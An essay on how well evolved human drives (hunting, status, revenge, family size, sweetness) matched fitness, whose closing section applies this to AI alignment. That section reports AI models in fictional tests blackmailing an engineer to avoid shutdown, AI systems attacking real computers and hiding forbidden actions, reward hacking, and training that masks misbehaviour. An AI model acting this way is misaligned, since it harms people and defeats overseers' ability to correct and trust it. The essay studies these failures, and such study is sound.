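Hill and colleagues suggest that meat is worth more than its calories because it contains protein and fat. A calorie of meat would have to be worth about two palm calories for hunting to be the better choice. In central Africa, foragers received about four and a half calories of starch for each calorie of meat they traded to farmers. If Ache meat were worth four times its calories, hunting would yield the equivalent of over 5,000 calories an hour, and all 26 foods would pass the test.

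The exchange rate cannot settle the matter, though, because it reflects how much people want meat and would be too high if their appetite overvalued it. Evidence from other species is more relevant. Deer on low-protein diets reproduced less successfully, and rats on high-fat diets matured earlier. But the Ache already ate far more protein than they needed, and extra meat presumably becomes less valuable as people eat more of it. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data, so the same data cannot also count as evidence for it.

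A rival explanation is that men hunt to gain status and mates. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite research reporting that good hunters attract allies, wives and lovers. Hunting also yields a more variable amount of food from day to day than gathering, so even an average hunter occasionally brings home a lot of food. If women reward such days, a man might have more children by hunting than by gathering, even though his family eats less. Hawkes has tested a hypothesis of this kind, called "showing off". Hill and colleagues were doubtful, because men's hunting success was consistent over longer periods and most rewards probably depended on their long-term record.

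Among the Hadza, men with a newborn in camp brought back more of the foods that people share less widely, which suggests that men hunt partly to feed their own families and not only for show. *Can Persistence Hunting Signal Male Quality?* notes that successful hunters have more children, but it is unclear whether this is because of their status or their food. The data also do not show whether nutrients or mates make up for the lost calories. If they do, men's preference for hunting may serve their fitness well, but if they don't, the shortfall could be large.

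### Status and men's children

Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of 33 nonindustrial societies. The studies measured men's status by physical size and strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by measures such as number of wives, births and surviving children. The overall correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.31.

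In this study, the correlation between men's status and reproduction was 0.18 among foragers, almost the same as among farmers. It was higher among herders, at 0.29, but not reliably so. This is evidence against the idea, plausible before the study, that status mattered little to reproduction until farming let some men accumulate land and animals. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, which covers 90 human populations, likewise finds that reproduction is about as unequal among foragers as among others. Men can also gain from status without wealth. *Polygyny without wealth* found that among the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of central Africa, a man's popularity in gift-giving games predicted whether he had more than one wife.

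In other primates, the correlation between a male's rank and his mating success was 0.80. Human males may gain less from rank because others can band together against a bully and women have more choice. The results also suggest that status helps men mainly through more wives and births. In societies where men could have several wives, status had a correlation of 0.30 with a man's number of surviving children, but only 0.08 with his children's chance of survival.

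A correlation of 0.19 means that differences in status account for less than 4% of the variation in men's reproduction, but status could still matter to selection. Suppose men average four surviving children, with a standard deviation of three. Men one standard deviation above average in status would then have, on average, 0.19 × 3 = 0.57 more children, or 14% more. If inherited differences in ambition produced even a tenth of that advantage, selection on ambition would be strong.

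The correlation also doesn't show whether men wanted status too much, too little or about the right amount, because the status they had depended on strength, family and luck as well as desire. Suppose the first daily hour a man spends seeking status adds 0.6 children, the second 0.4 and the third 0.2, while each hour subtracts 0.3 through injury and neglected work. Two hours would be best, and a man who spent three would have 0.1 fewer children. But whether every man spent two hours or three, luckier men would still end up with higher status and more children, so a researcher would find a positive correlation.

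If men's desire for status were at the strength that led to the most children, men who wanted status slightly more or slightly less would have almost as many. A strong relation between desire and number of children would therefore suggest that most men's desire was too weak or too strong. None of these studies measured desire separately from success, and all of them concerned men. The evidence explains why a desire for status could evolve, but doesn't show whether its strength tracked fitness well or poorly.

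### Killers among the Yanomamö

Revenge is harder to study because it can benefit people other than the avenger. If neighbours expect retaliation, they may leave a man's relatives alone, but a killing also makes another raid more likely. In *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988), Napoleon Chagnon examined what happened to killers in 12 Yanomamö villages in Venezuela. A man who had shot an arrow into a victim had to undergo a purification ritual, after which people called him *unokai*. About 44% of men aged 25 or older were *unokais*. Most of the killings happened during revenge raids, and most *unokais* had taken part in only one killing.

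*Unokais* averaged 4.91 children and other men 1.59. Much of this difference arises because the *unokais* were older. Chagnon therefore also compared men of similar ages:

| Estimated age | *Unokais* | Their average children | Other men | Their average children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 1.00 | 78 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.57 | 58 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 2.83 | 61 | 2.02 |
| 41 and over | 75 | 6.99 | 46 | 4.19 |

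If the other men had been spread across these age groups as the *unokais* were, they would have averaged about 3.0 children, and the *unokais* would have had about 60% more rather than three times as many. The *unokais* had more children because they had more wives. Among men over 40, *unokais* averaged 2.09 wives and other men 1.17, but *unokais* had no more children per wife.

Critics object that the age groups are too broad. In an exchange on the blog Natural Born Nonkillers, the anthropologist Douglas Fry cites the same age figures, which put over half the *unokais* but fewer than a fifth of the other men in the oldest group. That group has no upper age limit, so its *unokais* may also be older than its other men and have had more time to father children. Chagnon had to estimate everyone's age, so this is difficult to correct for.

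Ferguson concludes that Chagnon's data show no reproductive advantage for killers. According to Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare*, Ferguson also objected that killers were more likely to be headmen, who usually have more wives. Chagnon reports that all the headmen in the study were *unokais*. Leaving headmen out of the comparison would hide part of the benefit of killing if killing helped men become headmen, but would be right if men who were already headmen had to organise revenge. Chagnon did rule out kin group size as a common cause, since the three largest kin groups contained 49.4% of the population and 48.9% of the *unokais*. But he also thought that *unokais* might be more ambitious and hard-working, which could attract wives even without killing.

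### The men who died

Chagnon's tables also leave out dead men and their living children. If many men died trying to become *unokais*, the survivors' large families would overstate the reproductive benefit of aggression. Suppose every peaceful man lived past 40 and had 4.19 children, while aggressive men either died childless or lived to have 6.99. Aggressive men would still average more children unless more than 40% of them died childless. Violence caused about 30% of adult male deaths in the area, so early deaths could remove much of the advantage, but probably not all of it unless the age and headman problems had already reduced it.

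Chagnon answered that few recent victims seemed to be *unokais*. Of 15 people killed, four were women and nine were men under 30. But he did not have these men's histories, and a young man who died on his first raid would not yet have been an *unokai*. Raiding customs are better evidence for Chagnon's view. Raiders usually shot the first man they met, so a peaceful man could die for a killing his neighbour had committed.

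Those customs also spread the harm to the killer's relatives. Villagers had an average relatedness of 0.086. If retaliation killed a random villager who would otherwise have had four more children, the killer's inclusive fitness would fall by 0.086 × 4, or about 0.34. If it killed a brother with the same prospects, the loss would be 2. Chagnon found that *unokais* had lost about as many close relatives to violence as other men, so his data don't show that their revenge protected their kin. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because other men's relatives in the same village would have shared any protection.

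### Warriors elsewhere

In 2009, Stephen Beckerman and colleagues reported a different result for the Waorani of Ecuador. They interviewed and collected family histories from 95 men who had lived through the period of raiding. Penn State's *Warriors do not always get the girl* reports that the more warlike men had no more wives or children than milder men, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age.

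Beckerman and colleagues suggest that Yanomamö wars had peaceful intervals in which successful warriors could marry and raise children, whereas Waorani feuds rarely paused. Some Waorani attacked over events from their grandparents' time. The Yanomamö population had also been growing, while the Waorani, who numbered about 500 at first peaceful contact in 1958, seemed to be killing themselves off. The explanation is plausible, but two societies can differ in many other ways. Researchers also still had to examine the effects of raids on outsiders, which made up perhaps 20–25% of the raiding data, according to the School for Advanced Research's *Waorani Warfare*.

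In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham studied the Nyangatom, East African herders who raid mainly for livestock. Among younger men, frequent raiders had no more wives or children than others, but elders who had been prolific raiders in their youth had more of both. Young raiders usually had to give captured animals to older relatives, and could claim animals for marriage payments only later. The study included only 29 elders, all of whom had survived their raiding years. Because these men raided mainly for livestock, their reproductive success is weak evidence about revenge.

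The Waorani result comes closest to showing a shortfall, because milder Waorani men had more surviving children. But the men who fought most may have faced more threats or had more dead relatives to avenge, and a man who never retaliated might have endangered his brothers. If Ferguson is right that unequal access to steel tools drove Yanomamö warfare, the rewards of that warfare may also have been recent. So these data don't show either a good fit or a shortfall for revenge. A man might even have done best to retaliate while wishing that nobody had to. One young Yanomamö man, who had lost many relatives to violence, learned about police on a visit to the territorial capital and urged the governor to send some to his people.

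## How much of modern failure is old looseness

No study of a small-scale society gives a reliable figure for how far ancestral drives fell short of the best drives selection could have produced. But we can work out how much of today's shortfall any given figure would explain.

### Dividing the shortfall

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose ancestral parents raised 5 surviving children on average and would have raised 6 with the best feasible drives, while modern parents raise 2 and could raise 10. In this case, ancestral parents reached five sixths of what was possible, and modern parents reach one fifth.

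Suppose also that the old drives still lose the same proportion as before, one sixth. They would reduce 10 children to 8.3, and new conditions would reduce 8.3 to 2. By subtraction, old looseness accounts for 1.7 of the 8 missing children, or 21%. But if we take off the effect of new conditions first, they reduce 10 to 2.4, and old looseness accounts for only the last 0.4, or 5%. Logarithms give the same answer in either order, because they turn losses that multiply into losses that add:

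old looseness's share = ln(6/5) / ln(10/2) = 0.18 / 1.61 = 11%

New conditions account for the other 89%. If ancestral parents could have raised 12 children rather than 6, old looseness would account for ln(12/5) / ln(10/2), or 54%. The table gives the share for other invented maximums, with ancestral parents still raising 5 children and modern parents 2.

| Most that ancestral parents could have raised | Most that modern parents could raise | Share due to old looseness |
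|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 11% |
| 8 | 10 | 29% |
| 12 | 10 | 54% |
| 6 | 20 | 8% |
| 12 | 20 | 38% |

The share of modern failure that is old looseness depends heavily on the ancestral maximum, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. In the calculation from African surveys, women with eight births had 6.1 surviving children when 7.9 seemed possible. If ancestral parents fell short by the same proportion, and modern parents have 2 children when 10 are possible, old looseness would account for about 16% of the modern gap. The share would be smaller if the surveys missed some of the harm that extra births do.

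The modern maximum depends on what we count as possible. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children. If 1,000 were the maximum for a modern man, old looseness would account for only 3% of the gap in the first example. But few men could match him, because a limited number of women want donated sperm.

All these shares assume that the old proportional loss carries over to the present, which may be wrong. Suppose foragers lost a sixth of their possible children by giving too much food to infants who died anyway. Where nearly every infant survives, that mistake would cause almost no loss, and new conditions would account for the whole modern gap. An old error can also become much larger under new conditions.

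### Swedish families over four generations

Small modern families would not be a reproductive shortfall if they eventually led to more descendants. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and the advantage might pass down the generations until it produced larger families. Several mathematical models show that this could happen. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested whether it did in Sweden.

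Researchers studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, using records of their parents and of all their registered descendants up to 2009. The parents had 3.2 children on average, and the people born at the hospital had 1.7.

Children from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, after adjustment for their parents' social position and other differences. Children from small families were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Their own children and grandchildren had an advantage too, but it shrank with each generation. The size of the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education in the first generation, 1.1% in the second and 0.3% in the third.

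Small families did not lead to more descendants. Goodman and colleagues estimated long-term fitness by adding up the children each living descendant could still expect to have, weighted by relatedness. People from families of seven or more scored slightly higher than people from families of one or two, although more of them had died young.

For the people born at the hospital, long-term fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children they had. The line starts at zero, because a childless person leaves no descendants, so someone with four children had about twice the long-term fitness of someone with two. *When parental care hurts*, a review of modern parenting, reports that multigenerational studies of other rich populations also found that people with more children had more long-term descendants.

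This is strong evidence against the idea that having fewer children leads to more descendants later, at least over the generations studied. It does not show how many children a Swedish couple could have raised, because the number of descendants never fell as family size increased. People with many children may also have differed from others in health or in how much they wanted a family. The study began with one generation in one part of one country, so it cannot show whether these people's ancestors also had fewer children than would have given them the most descendants.

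### Contraception, costs and status

Contraception is the most familiar explanation for low fertility. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, which compares the evolutionary explanations, associates this one with Laland and Brown and classifies it as adaptive lag.

The timing is a problem for this explanation. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, family size in most European countries began to fall in the later nineteenth century, typically from more than five children per mother to fewer than three by about 1970. The contraceptive pill went on sale only in 1960. Couples had earlier ways of limiting births, including withdrawal and abstinence, but these meant giving up some of what sexual desire leads people to seek, so they must have had other reasons to want fewer children. The rural Dogon, by contrast, showed little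 interest in contraceptives when cheap ones arrived.

*Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* attributes low fertility in industrial societies to smaller ideal families, social norms, education, income and government policy, with contraception as the means. Contraception therefore explains how people have small families better than why they want them. It still matters because it lets a couple act on a mild preference for fewer children without giving up sex.

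Goodman and colleagues summarise the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's argument that people want smaller families because the costs of raising a child have changed. In his account, people evolved to seek wealth and status, and to balance these against the number of children they had, because wealth and status helped children survive and reproduce. Modern labour markets reward long education, so parents can keep spending on a child for twenty years or more and still see a benefit. But almost all children now survive, and few adults are too poor to have a family, so the extra spending no longer produces more descendants.

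This explains why rich people do not simply have more children. Lawson and a colleague (2010) found that poorer and less educated mothers perceived the greatest economic cost in having a second child, but wealthier and better educated mothers seemed to face the greatest costs for each child after that. The Swedish data fit this pattern, since growing up in a small family improved children's education most when the family was already well off. This may be because the state pays for ordinary schooling, while only richer parents can buy extra tuition, which they must divide among their children.

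But it is unclear whether ancestral parents limited births for this purpose. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder find little sign that people did so before modern economic development, apart from avoiding dangerously short birth intervals. Where brothers competed for land or cattle, parents usually favoured some heirs over others instead of having fewer children. And if women's bodies did most to limit births before modern contraception, selection could have done little to refine a conscious preference about family size. That preference may then always have matched fitness poorly, with little effect on how many children people had.

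People may also have few children because they want status for themselves. Time spent on education and a career delays the first birth, and some people who delay never have children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder point out that this can explain childlessness, whereas spending more on each child cannot. In the Swedish study, people who had at least one child averaged 2.3, compared with 1.7 for everyone. This implies that roughly a quarter had none, although some of those had died young. Long searches for a better partner may also delay births.

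*Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that wealth and status often go with more children in small-scale societies, especially for men, but that many studies of people who depend on markets find no relation or a negative one. This suggests status seeking once served fitness better than it does now. But the old relation was modest, so the desire for status may have tracked fitness somewhat loosely even then. Status also still helps somewhat. In the Swedish study, sons of well-off parents had more children than sons of poorer ones, mainly because fewer of them were childless.

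Spending on children is hard to separate from seeking status for oneself, because a couple who delay a birth to earn more may be doing both. The evolutionary anthropologist Ruth Mace has compared modern parenting to a runaway process in which each family tries to match a standard that other families keep raising. If she is right, part of the cost of a child comes from status competition.

Most of the decline in fertility seems to come from new conditions. The same populations had much larger families a few generations earlier, and their genes cannot have changed enough since then to explain the difference. But the old drives still determined how people responded to the new conditions. People who cared most about having many descendants would have used the new wealth to raise more children.

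### Overeating and the growth of small errors

According to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, the taste for sweetness once led people to eat ripe fruit before it spoiled or someone else took it. That taste now contributes to overeating. Much of the diabetes and heart disease that results comes after people have had their children, so overeating may reduce their fitness less than it harms their health.

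The Ache chose well among the foods they came across, but that shows little about whether their appetites would have stopped them eating too much if food had been unlimited. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people eat 100 calories more than they use on any day when food is plentiful. A forager with 60 such days a year stores 6,000 extra calories and uses them up in the lean months. Someone in a city with the same appetite has 365 such days and stores 36,500 calories in the first year, enough for nearly 5 kilograms of fat, though the gain would slow as a heavier body used more energy.

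Technology can also increase a drive's error by extending the range of things that satisfy it. Suppose people always choose the sweetest food available, but fitness is highest when a food's sweetness is 9 on some scale, and falls by 0.1% times the square of the distance from 9. If the sweetest wild food scores 10, choosing it reduces fitness by 0.1%, which researchers would be very unlikely to detect. If a factory makes a food that scores 30, the reduction is 0.1% × 21², or 44%.

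Removing the old error would hardly reduce the modern loss. If the best sweetness were exactly 10, people who chose the sweetest wild food would lose nothing, but the factory food, which is 20 units sweeter, would still reduce their fitness by 0.1% × 20², or 40%. Most of the modern loss occurs because people's desire for sweetness has no upper limit. The drive always had this flaw, but it did no harm while nothing sweeter than 10 existed.

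A flaw like this is not old looseness as defined here, because it did not make the drive less accurate in the conditions that selected it. The division by logarithms would attribute almost all of the loss to new conditions. That is right if we want to know how well the drive once worked, but it could lead readers to think the drive had no flaw before the factory opened.

Modern conditions have disrupted thirst less than the wish for status, perhaps because thirst has an upper limit. Unlimited clean water does little harm, but modern media let people compare themselves with the world's most successful strangers instead of a few dozen neighbours.

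Intelligence can magnify errors too, because people can work out how to satisfy a drive without getting the result it once led to. Dynomight calls this "reward hacking", a term from AI research for getting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. For example, bitterness is a good guide to poison for an animal that can only eat or refuse a berry, but a worse one for a cook who can add sugar.

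### What this means for AI

The argument from evolution to AI changes depending on whether human drives already tracked fitness poorly among foragers or began to do so only in modern environments. Suppose someone could supervise human evolution and change human drives, but had only ever seen foragers. If foragers raised 5 children when they could have raised 12, the supervisor would have known that something was wrong and could have tried to correct it. If they raised nearly as many as they could, the supervisor would have had no reason to change anything, and the failure would have come as a surprise once people had sugar factories and contraceptives.

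Yudkowsky's history, in which drives tracked fitness until conditions changed, is therefore the more worrying one if developers judge an AI by its behaviour in training, because loose drives would have produced visible errors earlier. But a drive can be loose from the start and also fail when conditions change, as in the sweetness example, where the small visible error had little to do with the large hidden one.

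On the opposing reading, loose ancestral drives make the prospects for AI worse, because they show how little control selection had over motives. Selection acted on hunger and sexual desire for hundreds of millions of years. If these drives still served fitness poorly, rewarding good results for a long time may not be enough to produce the motives one wants. An AI's developers might notice a fault during training and be unable to remove it.

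How much this should worry us depends on why the drives were loose. If a better drive needed a mutation that never arose, or if births were too rare and too dependent on luck to guide selection, the same limits need not apply to AI. The problem carries over much more directly if several motives led to the same behaviour, so that selection could not favour one over another, because training can also reward only what is detectable.

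Dynomight distinguishes two ways selection could have failed. It could have broken fitness into the wrong smaller goals, in place of ones such as food, safety, status and parenting, or it could have failed to make people pursue the right ones. Dynomight gives modern people invented scores for how strongly they still pursue seven such goals, averaging 8.2 out of 10. The exact scores mean little, but people do still care a great deal about most of these goals, and some go through years of fertility treatment to have a child. If this is right, selection had strong control over motives, and most of the modern failure comes from which motives it produced. The parenting score is one of the lowest, though, and dynomight thinks most people in the West could have more children if they cared more about it.

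AI training also differs from selection in ways that could help. Selection keeps or discards whole designs, according to how many descendants they leave. Training usually adjusts a model's internal settings directly to reduce its errors on many separate examples. Developers can choose those examples, include situations that have not happened yet, and test the model before releasing it. They can also give the model reasons for behaving well, whereas people evolved a taste for sweetness without being told why it mattered.

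Heylighen sees a larger difference. He argues that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, absorb human values from text and have no drives of their own for survival or dominance, so they lack the motives that make an AI takeover seem plausible. But models can also learn bad behaviour from text, so they may not need an animal's drives to behave badly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

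In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether correcting an AI model's behaviour in training also corrects it elsewhere. In fictional tests, they gave older versions of the company's model, Claude, a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

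Training on cases like the tests did not, however, reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never used blackmail after training on similar cases. But in situations far from those cases, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used broader methods.

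Different material carried over better. In one set of examples, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI had no opportunity to misbehave. These examples reduced misbehaviour in the original tests as much as a set of test-like cases 28 times larger, and the model also did better in the wider audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

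In another experiment, documents about that statement, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came largely from what the model had learned before its safety training, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs. If so, the model learned some of its worst behaviour from human text, which counts against Heylighen's more reassuring view.

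These experiments weaken the hopeful argument that developers can correct a loose fit once they see it. Developers may correct only the behaviour they are measuring, and the closer fit would then give no warning of any problem that remains. But the experiments also show that better training can affect behaviour well beyond the training cases. Kutasov and colleagues note that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test, and that their methods may work less well on more capable models.

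Corrections aimed at a measured fault sometimes work in new conditions too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these faults. A flaw like the unlimited taste for sweetness, which shows only when something sweeter is available, would not have been on such a list until someone tested the model in the conditions that reveal it.

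Good behaviour today may therefore be weak evidence of what a model will do when it has many more options. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. Lindsey's team hopes to anticipate such problems by studying a model's internals as well as its behaviour. In the sweetness example, examining the drive directly might have revealed that it had no upper limit, even though every forager was choosing almost exactly the right food.
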